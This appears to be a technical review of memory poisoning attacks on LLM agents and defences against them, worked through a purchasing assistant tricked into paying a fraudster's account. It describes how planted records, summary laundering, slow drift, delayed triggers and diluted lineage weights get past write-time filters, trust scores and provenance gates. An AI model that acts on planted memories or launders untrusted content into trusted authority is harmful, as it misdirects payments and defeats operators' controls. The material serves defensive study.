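2. After the agent has answered, the guard checks its code for dangerous operations and for relevance to the question. Each failed check lowers a trust score between 0 and 1.
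3. A second layer adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the dataset's correct one, optionally running the code again in isolation, and looking for known redirection phrases. Only records with a high enough score enter memory.
4. At retrieval, the score declines with the record's age. The harness drops records below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

Step 3 requires an answer key, which a working company doesn't have for Ana's invoices. Step 4 suits patient queries better than standing rules. Under step 4, R1, the oldest record in the purchasing assistant's store, would be the first to lose its trust, while R3 would be fresh when it mattered.

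The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries to agents on two models, and each model also served as its own guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23, scores 0.0 to 0.4 | 69, scores 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Saved | 0 | 82, all with score 1.0 |
| Poisoned records among those saved | 0 | 54 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept out poisoned records only by leaving the memory empty. On Gemini, two thirds of the saved records were poisoned. The 54 poisoned records and the 28 harmless ones all scored exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them, although the study concludes that operators must calibrate the threshold carefully. The deeper fault is that the score measured the model's confidence, which was as high for the attacks as for the harmless records. The poisoned records also contained the word "Knowledge:", which was on the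 guard's list, so a match was evidently not enough to block a write.

In the same study, having genuine memories already stored gave better protection. The attack worked on GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time when memory was empty. It worked under 7% of the time, without a filter, when memory already held six ordinary entries, two of them about the same patient. That result comes from one pair of patients and one question, and attack success rose to 38% when the harness retrieved ten memories instead of three.

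### Save policies and a retrieval screen

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, the July 2026 study that presented the GhostWriter attack, also tested a defence called AM-Sentry. AM-Sentry combines a policy for what to save with a screen that checks records again before they reach the prompt. The save policy comes in three strengths.

The weakest asks an LLM judge whether the information might be useful later. The middle one has the judge give four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

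usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The code saves the record if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The origin score ranges from 1.0 for the user's own statements to 0.2 for untrusted email and 0 for unknown sources. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact.

This formula is flawed because false facts and false contact details always pass the vulnerability test, however doubtful their source. Suppose the judge treats the account number in R3 as contact information that is essential, has low trust and comes from an unknown source. Its usefulness is 0.6 and its vulnerability is 0.1, so the code saves it. If the judge calls it a fact instead, its vulnerability is 0.

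The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any record that scores below 0.6 on potential for harm, and it computes a weighted average of the other six. A second judge then looks for signs that the record's text has manipulated the first judge. This policy might well stop R3, because a payee's account number can redirect money, but it might stop Northgate's real account number for the same reason.

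The researchers ran five memory systems on four models through a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then tried 16 attack scenarios five times each. The figures below are for politely worded false facts, which were the hardest to detect.

| Save policy | Share of poisoned records saved |
|---|---|
| A-MAC, an existing filter for usefulness only | 84% on average |
| Weakest | About 80% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% on GPT-5.4-mini, almost all on Gemini-2.5-Flash |
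| Middle | 70–84% on Gemini, 71% at the lowest on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Strictest | 15% on average for those three models, 77% on Llama 3.1 8B |

The retrieval screen drops records that are irrelevant to the query, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make unverifiable outside claims or contradict trusted information. When the screen was combined with the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three larger models, and 20% did on Llama. Without a defence, an average of about 60% of attacks did.

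A prompt-injection filter that asks ChatGPT to look for injected commands caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts. DataFilter, a model trained to filter prompt injections, caught none of either kind.

The effect on usefulness was small. The researchers asked each agent to recall facts and carry out tasks, including some where a deadline or contact had changed during the week. For the memory system they discuss in detail, the F1 score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings. Llama's score fell more because it blocked legitimate records indiscriminately. With GPT-5.4-mini, tool calls became somewhat more accurate as the policy became stricter.

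These are good results for a first attempt, but the attackers did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights by intuition. An attacker who had seen the middle formula would phrase everything as a fact to avoid detection.

### Records that look harmless alone

Many memory products keep only what seems important and rewrite it before saving, which unintentionally filters out some planted records. In the GhostWriter tests, Mem0 and ExpeL, the two memory systems that transform content first, were the only ones that did not save every planted record.

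*MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) describes an attack designed to defeat this kind of selection. The attacker words the harmful content so that the extraction step stores it as one coherent fact and its trigger phrase survives rewriting. Ordinary searches then don't return the record until that phrase appears in a query. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of attempts and remained effective against common defences such as filtering out text that a language model rates as improbable. Selective storage therefore helps keep a memory tidy, but a company should not count it as a security control.

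A reviewer who looked at such a record before its trigger appeared would probably find nothing wrong. A reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with R3 either, because its wording doesn't show whether the account number is right.

Harm can also come from a combination. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves these three notes over several weeks:

- Northgate's invoices are usually urgent.
- For urgent invoices, Ana prefers to pay first and do the paperwork afterwards.
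- A second approver's signature counts as paperwork.

Each could be a genuine note about how an office works. Together they give the agent a reason to pay Northgate $20,000 before anyone else has approved the payment, although R1 is unaltered and its tag is valid. Gao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *MemPoison*, describe this as a structural blind spot of write-time checks, which admit records that become harmful only when the harness retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. *MemIncept* exploits this gap by generating sets of harmless-looking queries that work together.

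*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks memories when the agent is about to use them. It derives a line of reasoning for the task from each of several related memories and compares the results. If one line of reasoning differs from the others, the system flags the memory behind it as an anomaly. When the system detects a failure, it also writes a short lesson into a separate memory, which the agent consults before later actions. These lessons address a problem specific to agents, in which a wrong action saved as a precedent makes further wrong actions more likely.

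Wei and colleagues report that this cut attack success by over 95% on several benchmarks with little loss of usefulness. The reduction is relative, so an attack that had worked 60% of the time would still work up to 3% of the time.

If Ana's store held records of three past payments to Northgate, all to account 2208, reasoning from any of them would lead to 2208 and reasoning from R3 would lead to 4471, so the conflict would be obvious. But R3 was the first record of Northgate's account, so the system would have had nothing to compare it with. The method would also flag a correct new number if Northgate changed banks, or a genuine memory if an attacker had supplied most of the related ones. It is better suited to stored examples of past tasks than to stored facts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* calls it inapplicable to facts because they contain no lines of reasoning to compare, but that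 seems too strong, since two account numbers for one supplier can contradict each other.

*DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour, regardless of whether the text looks suspicious. This could expose the second note about urgent invoices. It would help less with R3, because a correct account number determines a payment as much as a false one.

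### Slow drift and delayed triggers

The timing of a check also matters. A tester who examined the assistant after the first of the three notes about urgent invoices would see normal behaviour and might conclude that the attack had failed.

Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. One of them described the work in The Conversation, and Stuff republished the article. The attacks fell into four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations that judged one step at a time could miss backdoor triggering and slow drift, whose effects showed only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack succeeded, so an improvement after a warning sign is weak evidence of safety.

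*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access. The article gives no detection rates, so it does not show how many attacks step-by-step checks miss. It also notes that simulated attacks cannot show how common real ones are. The researchers recommend testing an agent over a whole sequence of interactions. For the purchasing assistant, that would mean planting a note, running several weeks of ordinary requests, and then asking for a payment above the limit.

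An agent can become less safe as its memory grows, even without an attacker. Al-Tawaha, Gu and Niu (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how often office assistants with eight memory designs violated safety rules as their memories accumulated, and found that the risk grew over time. A test of a newly installed agent can therefore understate the risk of one that has been running for months.

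Monitoring an agent's actions can catch some attacks that inspecting its records misses. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) found that when an agent looks up addresses through a visible memory tool, an attack succeeds only if the agent calls that tool before sending the email. An alarm could watch for that order of calls, but it would be useless for Ana's assistant, which looks up a supplier's account in memory before every legitimate payment.

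### When malicious writes are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, a large service's agents might make 500,000 memory writes a day, 50 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious writes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would correctly flag 45 writes a day and raise about 500 false alarms.

True alerts: 50 × 0.9 = 45
False alerts: 499,950 × 0.001 ≈ 500
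Share of alerts that are genuine: 45 ÷ 545 ≈ 8.3%

A reviewer would have to open about twelve alerts to find one attack, and five attacks a day would still get through. The table shows how these results change with different detectors. The last row uses the detection and false alarm rates of the best prompt-injection filter that Dash and colleagues tested.

| Detected | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share genuine |
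|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 500 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 50 | 500 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 67.67% | 1% | 34 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would help the reviewer far more than perfect detection would. MemShield's false alarm rate averaged 9.6%, but this was for batches of retrieved records, so the rate for individual writes could differ. A detector that wrongly flagged 9.6% of writes would raise about 48,000 false alerts a day.

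The figure of 50 malicious writes is assumed and may be too high, since few real attacks are on record. With five a day, fewer than 1% of alerts would be genuine, and reviewers tend to stop reading carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row.

The service can raise the share of alerts that are true by applying the detector only to writes an attacker could profit from. Suppose 2,000 of the daily writes contain new or changed bank details, and 20 of the 50 malicious writes are among them. At the same error rates, the detector would raise 18 true alerts and 2 false ones. This assumes the detector works as well on bank details as on other writes, which is optimistic because a false account number looks exactly like a real one. With only 2,000 such writes a day, the service could instead check each account number against the supplier's contract.

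## Tracing what a memory was derived from

If the harness signs each record on behalf of its writer, R3 carries a valid signature from the agent. The agent wrote the summary in R3, but the bank details came from a stranger's page. The write log records the page as the source, which helps an investigator after the payment. To stop the payment, the harness has to give the summary, and everything the agent later derives from it, the same low trust level as the page.

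### How a summary hides its source

Laundering can happen without a hidden command or forged signature. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow for future monitor setup. The model that writes the agent's memory may save this as the user's own workflow, and a later session then follows what looks like the user's history.

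In tests on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on tool-using agents, 96–100% of the memories made from hostile content presented it as user history, an accepted workflow or a confirmation, across the models tested as memory writers. With one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the planted content led to a harmful action in only 8% of cases, although 99% of the memories had lost their source. Counting only harmful actions would make that memory seem fairly safe, even though a model more likely to follow the planted content could later read the same store and act on it.

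Asking the model to mention sources in the text of a memory does not solve the problem. Of 30 synthetic attacks, 87% succeeded when an ordinary prompt produced the memories, and 97% succeeded when the prompt asked for readable notes about sources. The difference is only three attacks, but the notes clearly gave no protection when no program checked the source before the agent acted.

Released products have a similar fault. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found that five coding agents recorded outside text as the user's own words in 87–100% of attempts. Four other agents, which kept each message's sender in a separate field, did so in none.

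Agents can also create false authority without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports that they do so by restating old notes or failing to record a legitimate change. For example, Ana might withdraw an approval that the memory still lists. In the paper's synthetic tests, restoring the exact record of what was authorised removed nearly all the unauthorised actions.

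### Links, weights and trust levels

*MemLineage* (May 2026) stores the connection between a record and its sources as links. When the agent writes a record, the harness lists as parents the records and documents that the model had just retrieved. Each link gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the new text. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content, such as the user's own statements, to 3 for outside content, and anything at 2 or above counts as untrusted. The level of a new record c is

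trust(c) = max over its parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

where w(p, c) is the weight of the link, τ is a threshold that the operator sets, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Only links above the threshold count, and the new record takes the worst level among them.

Suppose R3 has two parents, the criminal's page (level 3, weight 0.9) and Ana's question (level 0, weight 0.4). With a threshold of 0.30, both links count, so R3 gets level 3. The nightly job then builds R5, the list of supplier accounts, from R3 (weight 0.6) and a trusted record of Halden Print's account (weight 0.8). All of R5 also gets level 3, including the line about Halden Print.

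An untrusted label reaches the end of any chain whose links are all above the threshold. The proof is short, since each such link passes on at least its parent's level. Everything therefore depends on the weights, and *MemLineage* proposes three ways to set them:

- Every retrieved parent gets a weight of 1. This involves no guessing, but an irrelevant web page makes the new record untrusted.
- A second language model, the judge, reads the parents and scores the influence of each.
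- The harness reads the attention values inside the model. This requires a model with open weights, and the paper reports no results for it.

A newer system, *LMLineage* (2026), estimates how much of each sentence came from each source. In a recorded OpenClaw session, it attributed 66% of one sentence to a tool result and the rest to the model. A gate that used these sentence-level estimates could mark the Northgate line in R5 as untrusted without marking Halden Print's, but errors in the estimates would carry over to its decisions.

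### Chains of several summaries

A summary can become the source of another summary, and the label can be lost at each step. *MemLineage* models a judge whose confidence falls with each step, giving the link at step K a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

| Step K | Weight | Label at τ = 0.10 | Label at τ = 0.30 | Label at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
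| 3 | 0.441 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Kept | Lost | Lost |

With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label persists through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. A record with no link above the threshold falls back to level 0, so the harness treats the fifth summary as fully trusted.

A higher threshold makes the system less safe, even though it sounds stricter. An operator who tested only one summary would find that 0.50 works and might never see it fail at the third summary. The threshold has to be below 0.216 for chains of five steps, and the paper recommends at most 0.10, the highest value tested below that limit.

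No model produced these weights, and real ones may not decline steadily. Each weight compares a record with its immediate parent, so a fifth summary that closely follows the fourth should score about as high as the first summary did against the page. Long chains are still risky because a single low score breaks the chain. If a judge missed 5% of links at random, about 23% of five-step chains would lose the label (1 − 0.95^5).

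### The check before a sensitive action

When the model outputs a sensitive tool call, a gate outside the model finds the labelled memories in the prompt that the call's arguments refer to. For a payment to account 4471, the gate finds R3 and stops the payment because R3's level is 3. Ana can still ask what the agent knows about Northgate, because untrusted records remain available for ordinary questions.

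Under a second rule, the operator lists the kinds of source that may supply each argument. The recipient of a payment, for example, might have to come from a signed contract or from Ana's current request. If a call breaks a rule, the gate can refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted records and have the agent try again. It can also repair the call. If the contract gives Northgate's account as 2208, the gate replaces 4471 with 2208, logs both sources and retries.

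Repair is the most useful response for Ana because her invoice gets paid. It also requires the most preparation, since the company first has to label its contracts, invoices and contact lists as trusted sources.

*MAP-Graph* (2026) uses a similar gate for several agents that share a memory. If one agent summarises a poisoned document and another relies on the summary, the record still has a path back to the document, so the gate can block the action.

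### Tests of MemLineage

The main test combines three kinds of attack with three setups.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and Merkle log | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants records under an unregistered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A harmful record arrives by a permitted route, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent derives a harmful record from outside text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

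Signatures alone stop one of the three attack families, and the full system stops all three. However, the test replaces the agent with a program that follows fixed steps, so 1,000 reruns gave identical output. The test confirms that the code follows its own rules, but it cannot show how often an attack would succeed against a real model. The runs also gave every parent a weight of 1, so they do not show that a judge can set the weights correctly.

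In a smaller test with live models, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document into memory in the first session. In the second, it retrieved only the summary before proposing a tool call. The table shows how often the sensitive call went through, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Trials per setup | No defence | *MemLineage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
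| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 20% (6–51%) | 0% (0–28%) |

A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the call under any setup. The intervals in each row overlap, and the undefended agents made only seven harmful calls in total. The small sample matters less for the zeros because ordinary code blocks the calls, as with Sharma's keyed tags. The zeros still depend on the harness having recorded the right parent.

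The gate also ran on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, with an agent deliberately set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded on all six tasks both without a defence and with signatures alone, but on none with the gate. With plain refusal, the agent finished the user's own task in only two cases. Removing the untrusted text and retrying raised that to four, but the gate had to block 31 calls because the model kept repeating the bad payment. Repair also allowed the agent to finish four, with four blocked calls and four repaired ones. These runs test the gate but not lineage, because AgentDojo has no memory between sessions and the testers took the trusted bill details from the benchmark's own answers.

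### Coarse and fine tainting

Security engineers call this general method tainting: marking data as untrusted and passing the mark on to whatever a program derives from it. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives each derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs. It traces this rule to a policy that Biba published in 1977, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted.

Coarse tainting marks a whole session. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page makes everything saved in that session untrusted. If Ana had also given the assistant a delivery address in session 2093, the address would be marked untrusted along with the criminal's account number.

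Fine tainting marks each record according to the sources that support it. It can miss a source, especially if an attacker writes text that obscures the boundary between sources. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and separately limits what the agent's process may do, so a mislabelled memory does not give the agent new permissions.

*MemLineage* compares blanket tainting with the finer gate on 13 scripted actions that mix trusted and untrusted content in one turn, across payments, emails, file access and web requests. Blanket tainting blocked all 13 actions. The finer gate let the agent complete 9 of them and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. The other four actions probably had no trusted value to use, and the gate blocks such actions by design.

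This result comes from the rule on individual arguments, not from the link weights, so it supports checking each argument separately but doesn't show whether influence scores are worth having.

Xu and colleagues apply the least-trusted rule to individual claims, so each claim in a summary gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Under this rule, R5 could support a payment to Halden Print but not one to Northgate. Their gate uses stored identifiers to match the arguments of a call to memories, and if several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. In their tests with correct labels, the gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, and actions the user had confirmed still worked.

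Even fine-grained tainting usually tracks only the data that ends up in the tool call. Suppose a web page convinces the agent that Ana wants Halden Print paid twice this month. The account number and the amount come from trusted records, so neither is tainted, yet the page caused the payment. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that a gate that tracks copied data but not how data influences decisions fails the paper's standard of "Reasoning Integrity".

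### Missing parents and diluted weights

*MemLineage* includes scripted tests of three ways to bypass its own rules. One is the long chain of summaries. In another, the agent writes a record without naming its untrusted parent, and no search immediately precedes the write. The record has no links, so it gets level 0, and the harmful action goes through.

The harness normally fills in a memory's parents from the most recent search. If the agent retrieved R3, searched for something else and then saved a note, the note's list of parents would apparently omit R3. The cautious rule for the write log avoids this by listing everything in the prompt as a source.

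The third way is to dilute the weight. The attacker makes trusted text appear to account for most of the new record, so the judge gives the untrusted parent a low weight. With a threshold of 0.30, the gate allowed the harmful action when the weight was 0.20 and blocked it when the weight was 0.50.

Some of the judge's safeguards could help an attacker here. To limit the amount of text it processes, the judge reads at most 20 parents and only the first 2,000 characters of each. It would miss an account number further down a long page and might give the page a low score. If the connection to the judge fails, the harness assigns a low weight. The paper presents this as the safe choice, but it is safe only while that weight stays above the threshold, because the harness ignores any parent below it.

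Three stricter settings block the attacks in the scripted tests.

| Setting | Attack that it blocks | Cost on four harmless workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse sensitive actions that rest on a record without parents | Omitted parent | Blocks one of the four |
| Set τ to 0 for recorded links | Diluted weight | None |
| Lower τ for summaries of summaries | Long chain | None |

The drawbacks were identified by analyzing the rules, not by observing live use. The rules block an ordinary workflow in which a user saves an instruction and the agent carries it out later. If Ana asked the assistant to remember a monthly payment to Halden Print, either she would have to confirm the payment when it fell due or the record would need an explicit trusted parent.

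The first setting also catches only records that list no parents at all. If a record lists Ana's message as a parent but omits the web page, the gate lets it through. With τ at 0, every parent with any influence counts. This is close to giving every parent a weight of 1, so the operator loses most of the benefit of having a judge.

### Authority fixed by origin

Louck (June 2026) argues that a defence should not rest on evidence that an attacker can alter, such as the text of a record or an inferred link. His system, Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable (TMA-NM), sets what a record may do when the harness saves it, based on the record's origin. Statements from the user and results from approved tools can support sensitive actions. The agent's own notes can only inform, and outside content cannot support a sensitive action at all, although the agent may still mention it in an answer.

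Distrust passes to everything made from an untrusted record. Together with the rule for raising authority, this is meant to close three laundering channels.

| Channel | Example | Response of TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | The agent rewrites the criminal's page as R3 | R3 inherits the page's distrust |
| Trusted-tool echo | The agent passes the page to an approved tool, which returns the account number | The result inherits the distrust of the tool's inputs |
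| Manufactured corroboration | The criminal puts account 4471 on five websites | Repetition by untrusted sources adds no authority |

TMA-NM gives a tool's result the least trusted label among the visible inputs, but it does not track what happens inside the tool. If an approved tool fetched the criminal's page by itself, the only visible input might be the name "Northgate", and TMA-NM would label the number as trusted. A company should therefore approve only tools that draw on data it already trusts, such as its own supplier register.

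*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) independently found that a defence based on source rankings failed when an attacker sent false content through a trusted tool, with attack success returning to 100%. Passing the untrusted origin along with the content reduced attack success to 0%, though the paper leaves tracking that origin to future work.

Before a sensitive action, TMA-NM goes through four steps.

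1. It reads the value that matters from the tool call, such as the recipient's account.
2. It looks for retrieved untrusted records that push that value. If there are none, it allows the call.
3. It counts the independent trusted principals that confirm the value. If there are at least two, it allows the call.
4. It looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, it marks the authorisation as used and allows the call. Otherwise it refuses.

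For the payment to 4471, step 2 finds R3. The supplier register and the bank both list 2208 for Northgate, so neither confirms 4471, and the payment waits for Ana. Her authorisation would cover one tool, one account and one amount, so the agent could not reuse it for another payee.

Two principals count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. In Louck's test, a single compromised principal could not get a false value accepted, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three confirmations stopped the two-principal attack.

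### The three theorems

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence D gives to record x, on a scale where untrusted content ranks below the agent's notes and the agent's notes rank below trusted content. The defence is malleable if an attacker can apply some combination f of the three channels and get

D(f(x)) > D(x)

without consent from the user or a trusted principal. Louck proves three statements about a small model of an agent's memory:

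- Any gate that decides from content, or from a link inferred from content, is malleable and can permit an unauthorised action. The counterexample has three steps, in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- Without origin labels fixed at the time of writing, an unauthorised action is possible.
- With TMA-NM's gate, no possible state of the model contains an unauthorised action.

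The model allows up to three records and two sessions, and it requires two confirmations. A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps, found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states under TMA-NM. Louck also argues that the result holds for any number of records and sessions. The program checked part of that argument on the small model, and he did the rest by hand.

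All the guarantees assume that the harness labels every origin correctly from an authenticated channel. A harness can handle a missing label safely by refusing, but it cannot recognise a false one. Xu and colleagues tested a similar assumption in their own system. With 20% of source labels missing, the gate still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate confirmed actions that worked fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they lowered 10% of the risk ratings, about 11% did.

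The model also leaves out the hardest practical step, which is deciding what origin a new record inherits. In the model, paraphrasing changes a record's text and links but not its origin, whereas a real agent writes a new record and the harness has to assign the origin. When the agent wrote R3, the prompt held both the criminal's page and Ana's question. The harness could count everything in the prompt as a source, but that is coarse tainting again. Picking out only the sources that mattered would mean guessing which ones influenced the record, which TMA-NM was meant to avoid.

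### TMA-NM against other defences

Louck compared five setups on eight models from six companies. The figures are the percentages of attacks in which the harmful action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average of three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 |
| Control of data flow within one session | 84 | 68 |
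| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

With TMA-NM, the direct attack and each laundering channel succeeded in 0 of 192 attempts (95% interval 0–2%). All five setups allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. When Mem0 was the memory store, half the attempts succeeded without a defence, and 0 of 96 succeeded with TMA-NM.

These are strong numbers, but Louck built the benchmark and also wrote the rival defences, each as a short decision rule in the style of a published system. The 68% equals the rate with no defence because of how the rules work. His content score accepts a value if any supporting record looks harmless, and his single-session control treats stored memory as clean.

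The lineage figure, 47%, is the most open to dispute. Louck's version assumes that paraphrasing removes the link to the source, but in *MemLineage*'s main test the harness records every retrieved parent with a weight of 1, so paraphrasing removes no links. In another of Louck's studies, the lineage version let correctly labelled outside records support an action unless they conflicted with a registry, whereas *MemLineage*'s gate is designed to refuse such actions. The 47% is therefore reasonable evidence of the risk when lineage links are lost, but a poor estimate of how *MemLineage* itself would perform.

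Louck tested a stricter lineage rule that refuses any action whose origin is unclear. The success rate of attacks through self-summarisation fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through trusted-tool echo still worked 74% of the time, and the rule blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin. He accepts that lineage could close the tool channel if each value carried an origin label, but he counts such a system as a form of TMA-NM, so his first theorem rules out fewer lineage designs than it seems to.

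### Weighted links or fixed origins

Weighted links should keep more memories usable. Suppose the criminal's page is still in the prompt when Ana tells the assistant that Halden Print has moved to account 3310, and the agent saves this in its own words. A harness that counts the whole prompt as a source would mark the record untrusted, and Ana would have to confirm the next payment. An accurate judge would determine that the page contributed nothing and leave the record trusted. It is unknown how often a real judge would get this right, because *MemLineage* leaves that test to later work.

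Setting a record's authority by its origin requires no such score, at least when the record has one clear source. That makes it the better choice for payments, because an extra confirmation takes Ana a few seconds, while a wrong guess could cost the company the whole invoice. The harness can also reduce confirmations by saving Ana's message word for word as user input, so that its origin is clear.

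Extending the same distrust to search would be a mistake. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded false statements that made up 1.2% of a memory, and the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. Ranking trusted records higher raised the share from 32% to 70% in a version where most untrusted content was harmless. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted channels, the ranking pushed all of them out of the results, and only 4% of answers were right. The purchasing assistant gets most of its information about new suppliers from their websites, so it should keep those records searchable and check them only before a sensitive action.

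Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM does not prevent untrusted memory from biasing what the agent tells its user. For example, if Ana asks for Northgate's account number and types the answer into the bank's website herself, the agent makes no payment call, so neither gate runs.

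## Separating user memory from system memory

A gate that checks only a record's origin would allow the harness to load R4, Ben's delivery note, into Ana's session, because Ben wrote the note himself. To prevent this, the harness must track which sessions each record may affect and who may change it.

### Four scopes

System scope covers every session, team scope covers the sessions of a defined group, and user scope covers one person's sessions. Session scope covers only the current conversation, and the harness deletes those records when the conversation ends.

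In the table, proposing means asking the harness to save or change something. Writing means having the authority that makes the harness do it.

| Scope | Record | Read | Propose | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | R1, the second-approver rule | Every session | Ana, Ben or the agent, as a request to the operator | Operator | Operator |
| Team | None of the four (example: the department's delivery days) | Members' sessions | Members, and the agent working for them | Team steward | Team steward |
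| User | R2, Ana's invoice grouping | Ana's sessions | Ana, and the agent working for her | Ana | Ana |
| User | R3, Northgate's account | Ana's sessions | The agent working for Ana | The agent, with the web page as origin | Ana, or the operator in an investigation |
| User | R4, Ben's warehouse | Ben's sessions | Ben, and the agent working for him | Ben | Ben |
| Session | None of the four (example: two toner quotes that Ana is comparing) | That session | The user and the agent | The agent | The harness, at the end |

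R3 shows that scope and trust are separate properties, since it is in Ana's scope but is no more reliable than the web page.

Teams usually need finer roles than "member". *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) defines three roles for a shared workspace. Owners control everything, and stewards can edit the workspace's contents and task specifications. Viewers can load the workspace, ask questions about it and extend it with their own data, but they cannot change the original.

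Some products separate memory by agent instead of by user. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of cooperating agents. It has four scopes: one agent, a group of agents, a whole customer account, and records under a special policy. These scopes suit a company whose billing agent and planning agent should see different records. They would not separate Ana's memory from Ben's, because the same purchasing assistant serves both, and a record scoped to that agent would be visible in both users' sessions. To separate them, the company would have to give the assistant a different agent identity for each user.

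### Biba's rule and secrecy between users

Biba's 1977 policy assigns an integrity level to every principal and every record. Suppose the operator and R1 have level 2, Ana and Ben and their own records have level 1, and outside content has level 0. With I(x) for the level of x, the strict version has two rules:

s may change o only if I(s) ≥ I(o)
s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s)

The upper rule stops Ana from changing R1 directly. But if a nightly job at level 2 reads everyone's notes and rewrites the company's rules from them, a sentence in her notes could still change R1. The lower rule prevents this by forbidding a job at level 2 to read her notes.

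The lower rule would be unworkable for the assistant itself, since an agent at Ana's level could not read a web page. Lowering the agent's level after it reads the page would lead back to coarse tainting. The strict version is practical for system memory because few programs need to write there, and the company can make sure that none of them takes users' notes as input.

Confidentiality protects against a different kind of flow, and often permits what integrity forbids.

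| Flow | Integrity | Confidentiality between users |
|---|---|---|
| R1 reaches Ana's session | Allowed | Allowed, since R1 is no secret from staff |
| Ana's public remark changes R1 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ben's R4 reaches Ana's session | Allowed, since both have level 1 | Forbidden |
| Ben's private note becomes a system rule | Forbidden | Forbidden, since Ana's sessions would load it |

The harness needs to check both who can read memory and who can change it, because read checks alone would let a user raise the payment limit, and write checks alone would let that user's session load another user's passwords.

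### Taking the user's identity from the login

The harness should use the identity from Ana's login for every memory operation in her session, including searches, not only when it logs writes.

A common mistake is to give the model a memory tool with an argument such as `user_id`, which lets the model choose the owner of each record. If Ana mentions that Ben wants his orders delivered to Leeds, the model may enter Ben as the owner, and a web page can contain text designed to make it enter "system". A harness that accepts these values will store the records under the wrong owner. It is safer to leave the argument out of the tool. If a library requires it, the harness should overwrite the model's value.

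MemClaw applies the same principle to API calls. When a request uses a credential tied to one agent, MemClaw's gateway removes any identity the caller sent and adds the identity of the agent that owns the credential. This works only if different parties hold different credentials. The review interface in Munirathinam's memorywire uses a single shared token, so it cannot distinguish between human operators, although it does check that each record belongs to the agent named in the session.

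Background jobs are easy to get wrong because they have no login. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a bug in a memory system that treated records with an empty owner field as system memory. A job that extracted facts from conversations created its records without an owner, so when a user called Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3 p.m., that fact went into memory that every user could read. The developers found the bug before any outside user was exposed to it and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the source record to the new one. They also found that any stage that creates a new event without naming an actor falls back to system scope.

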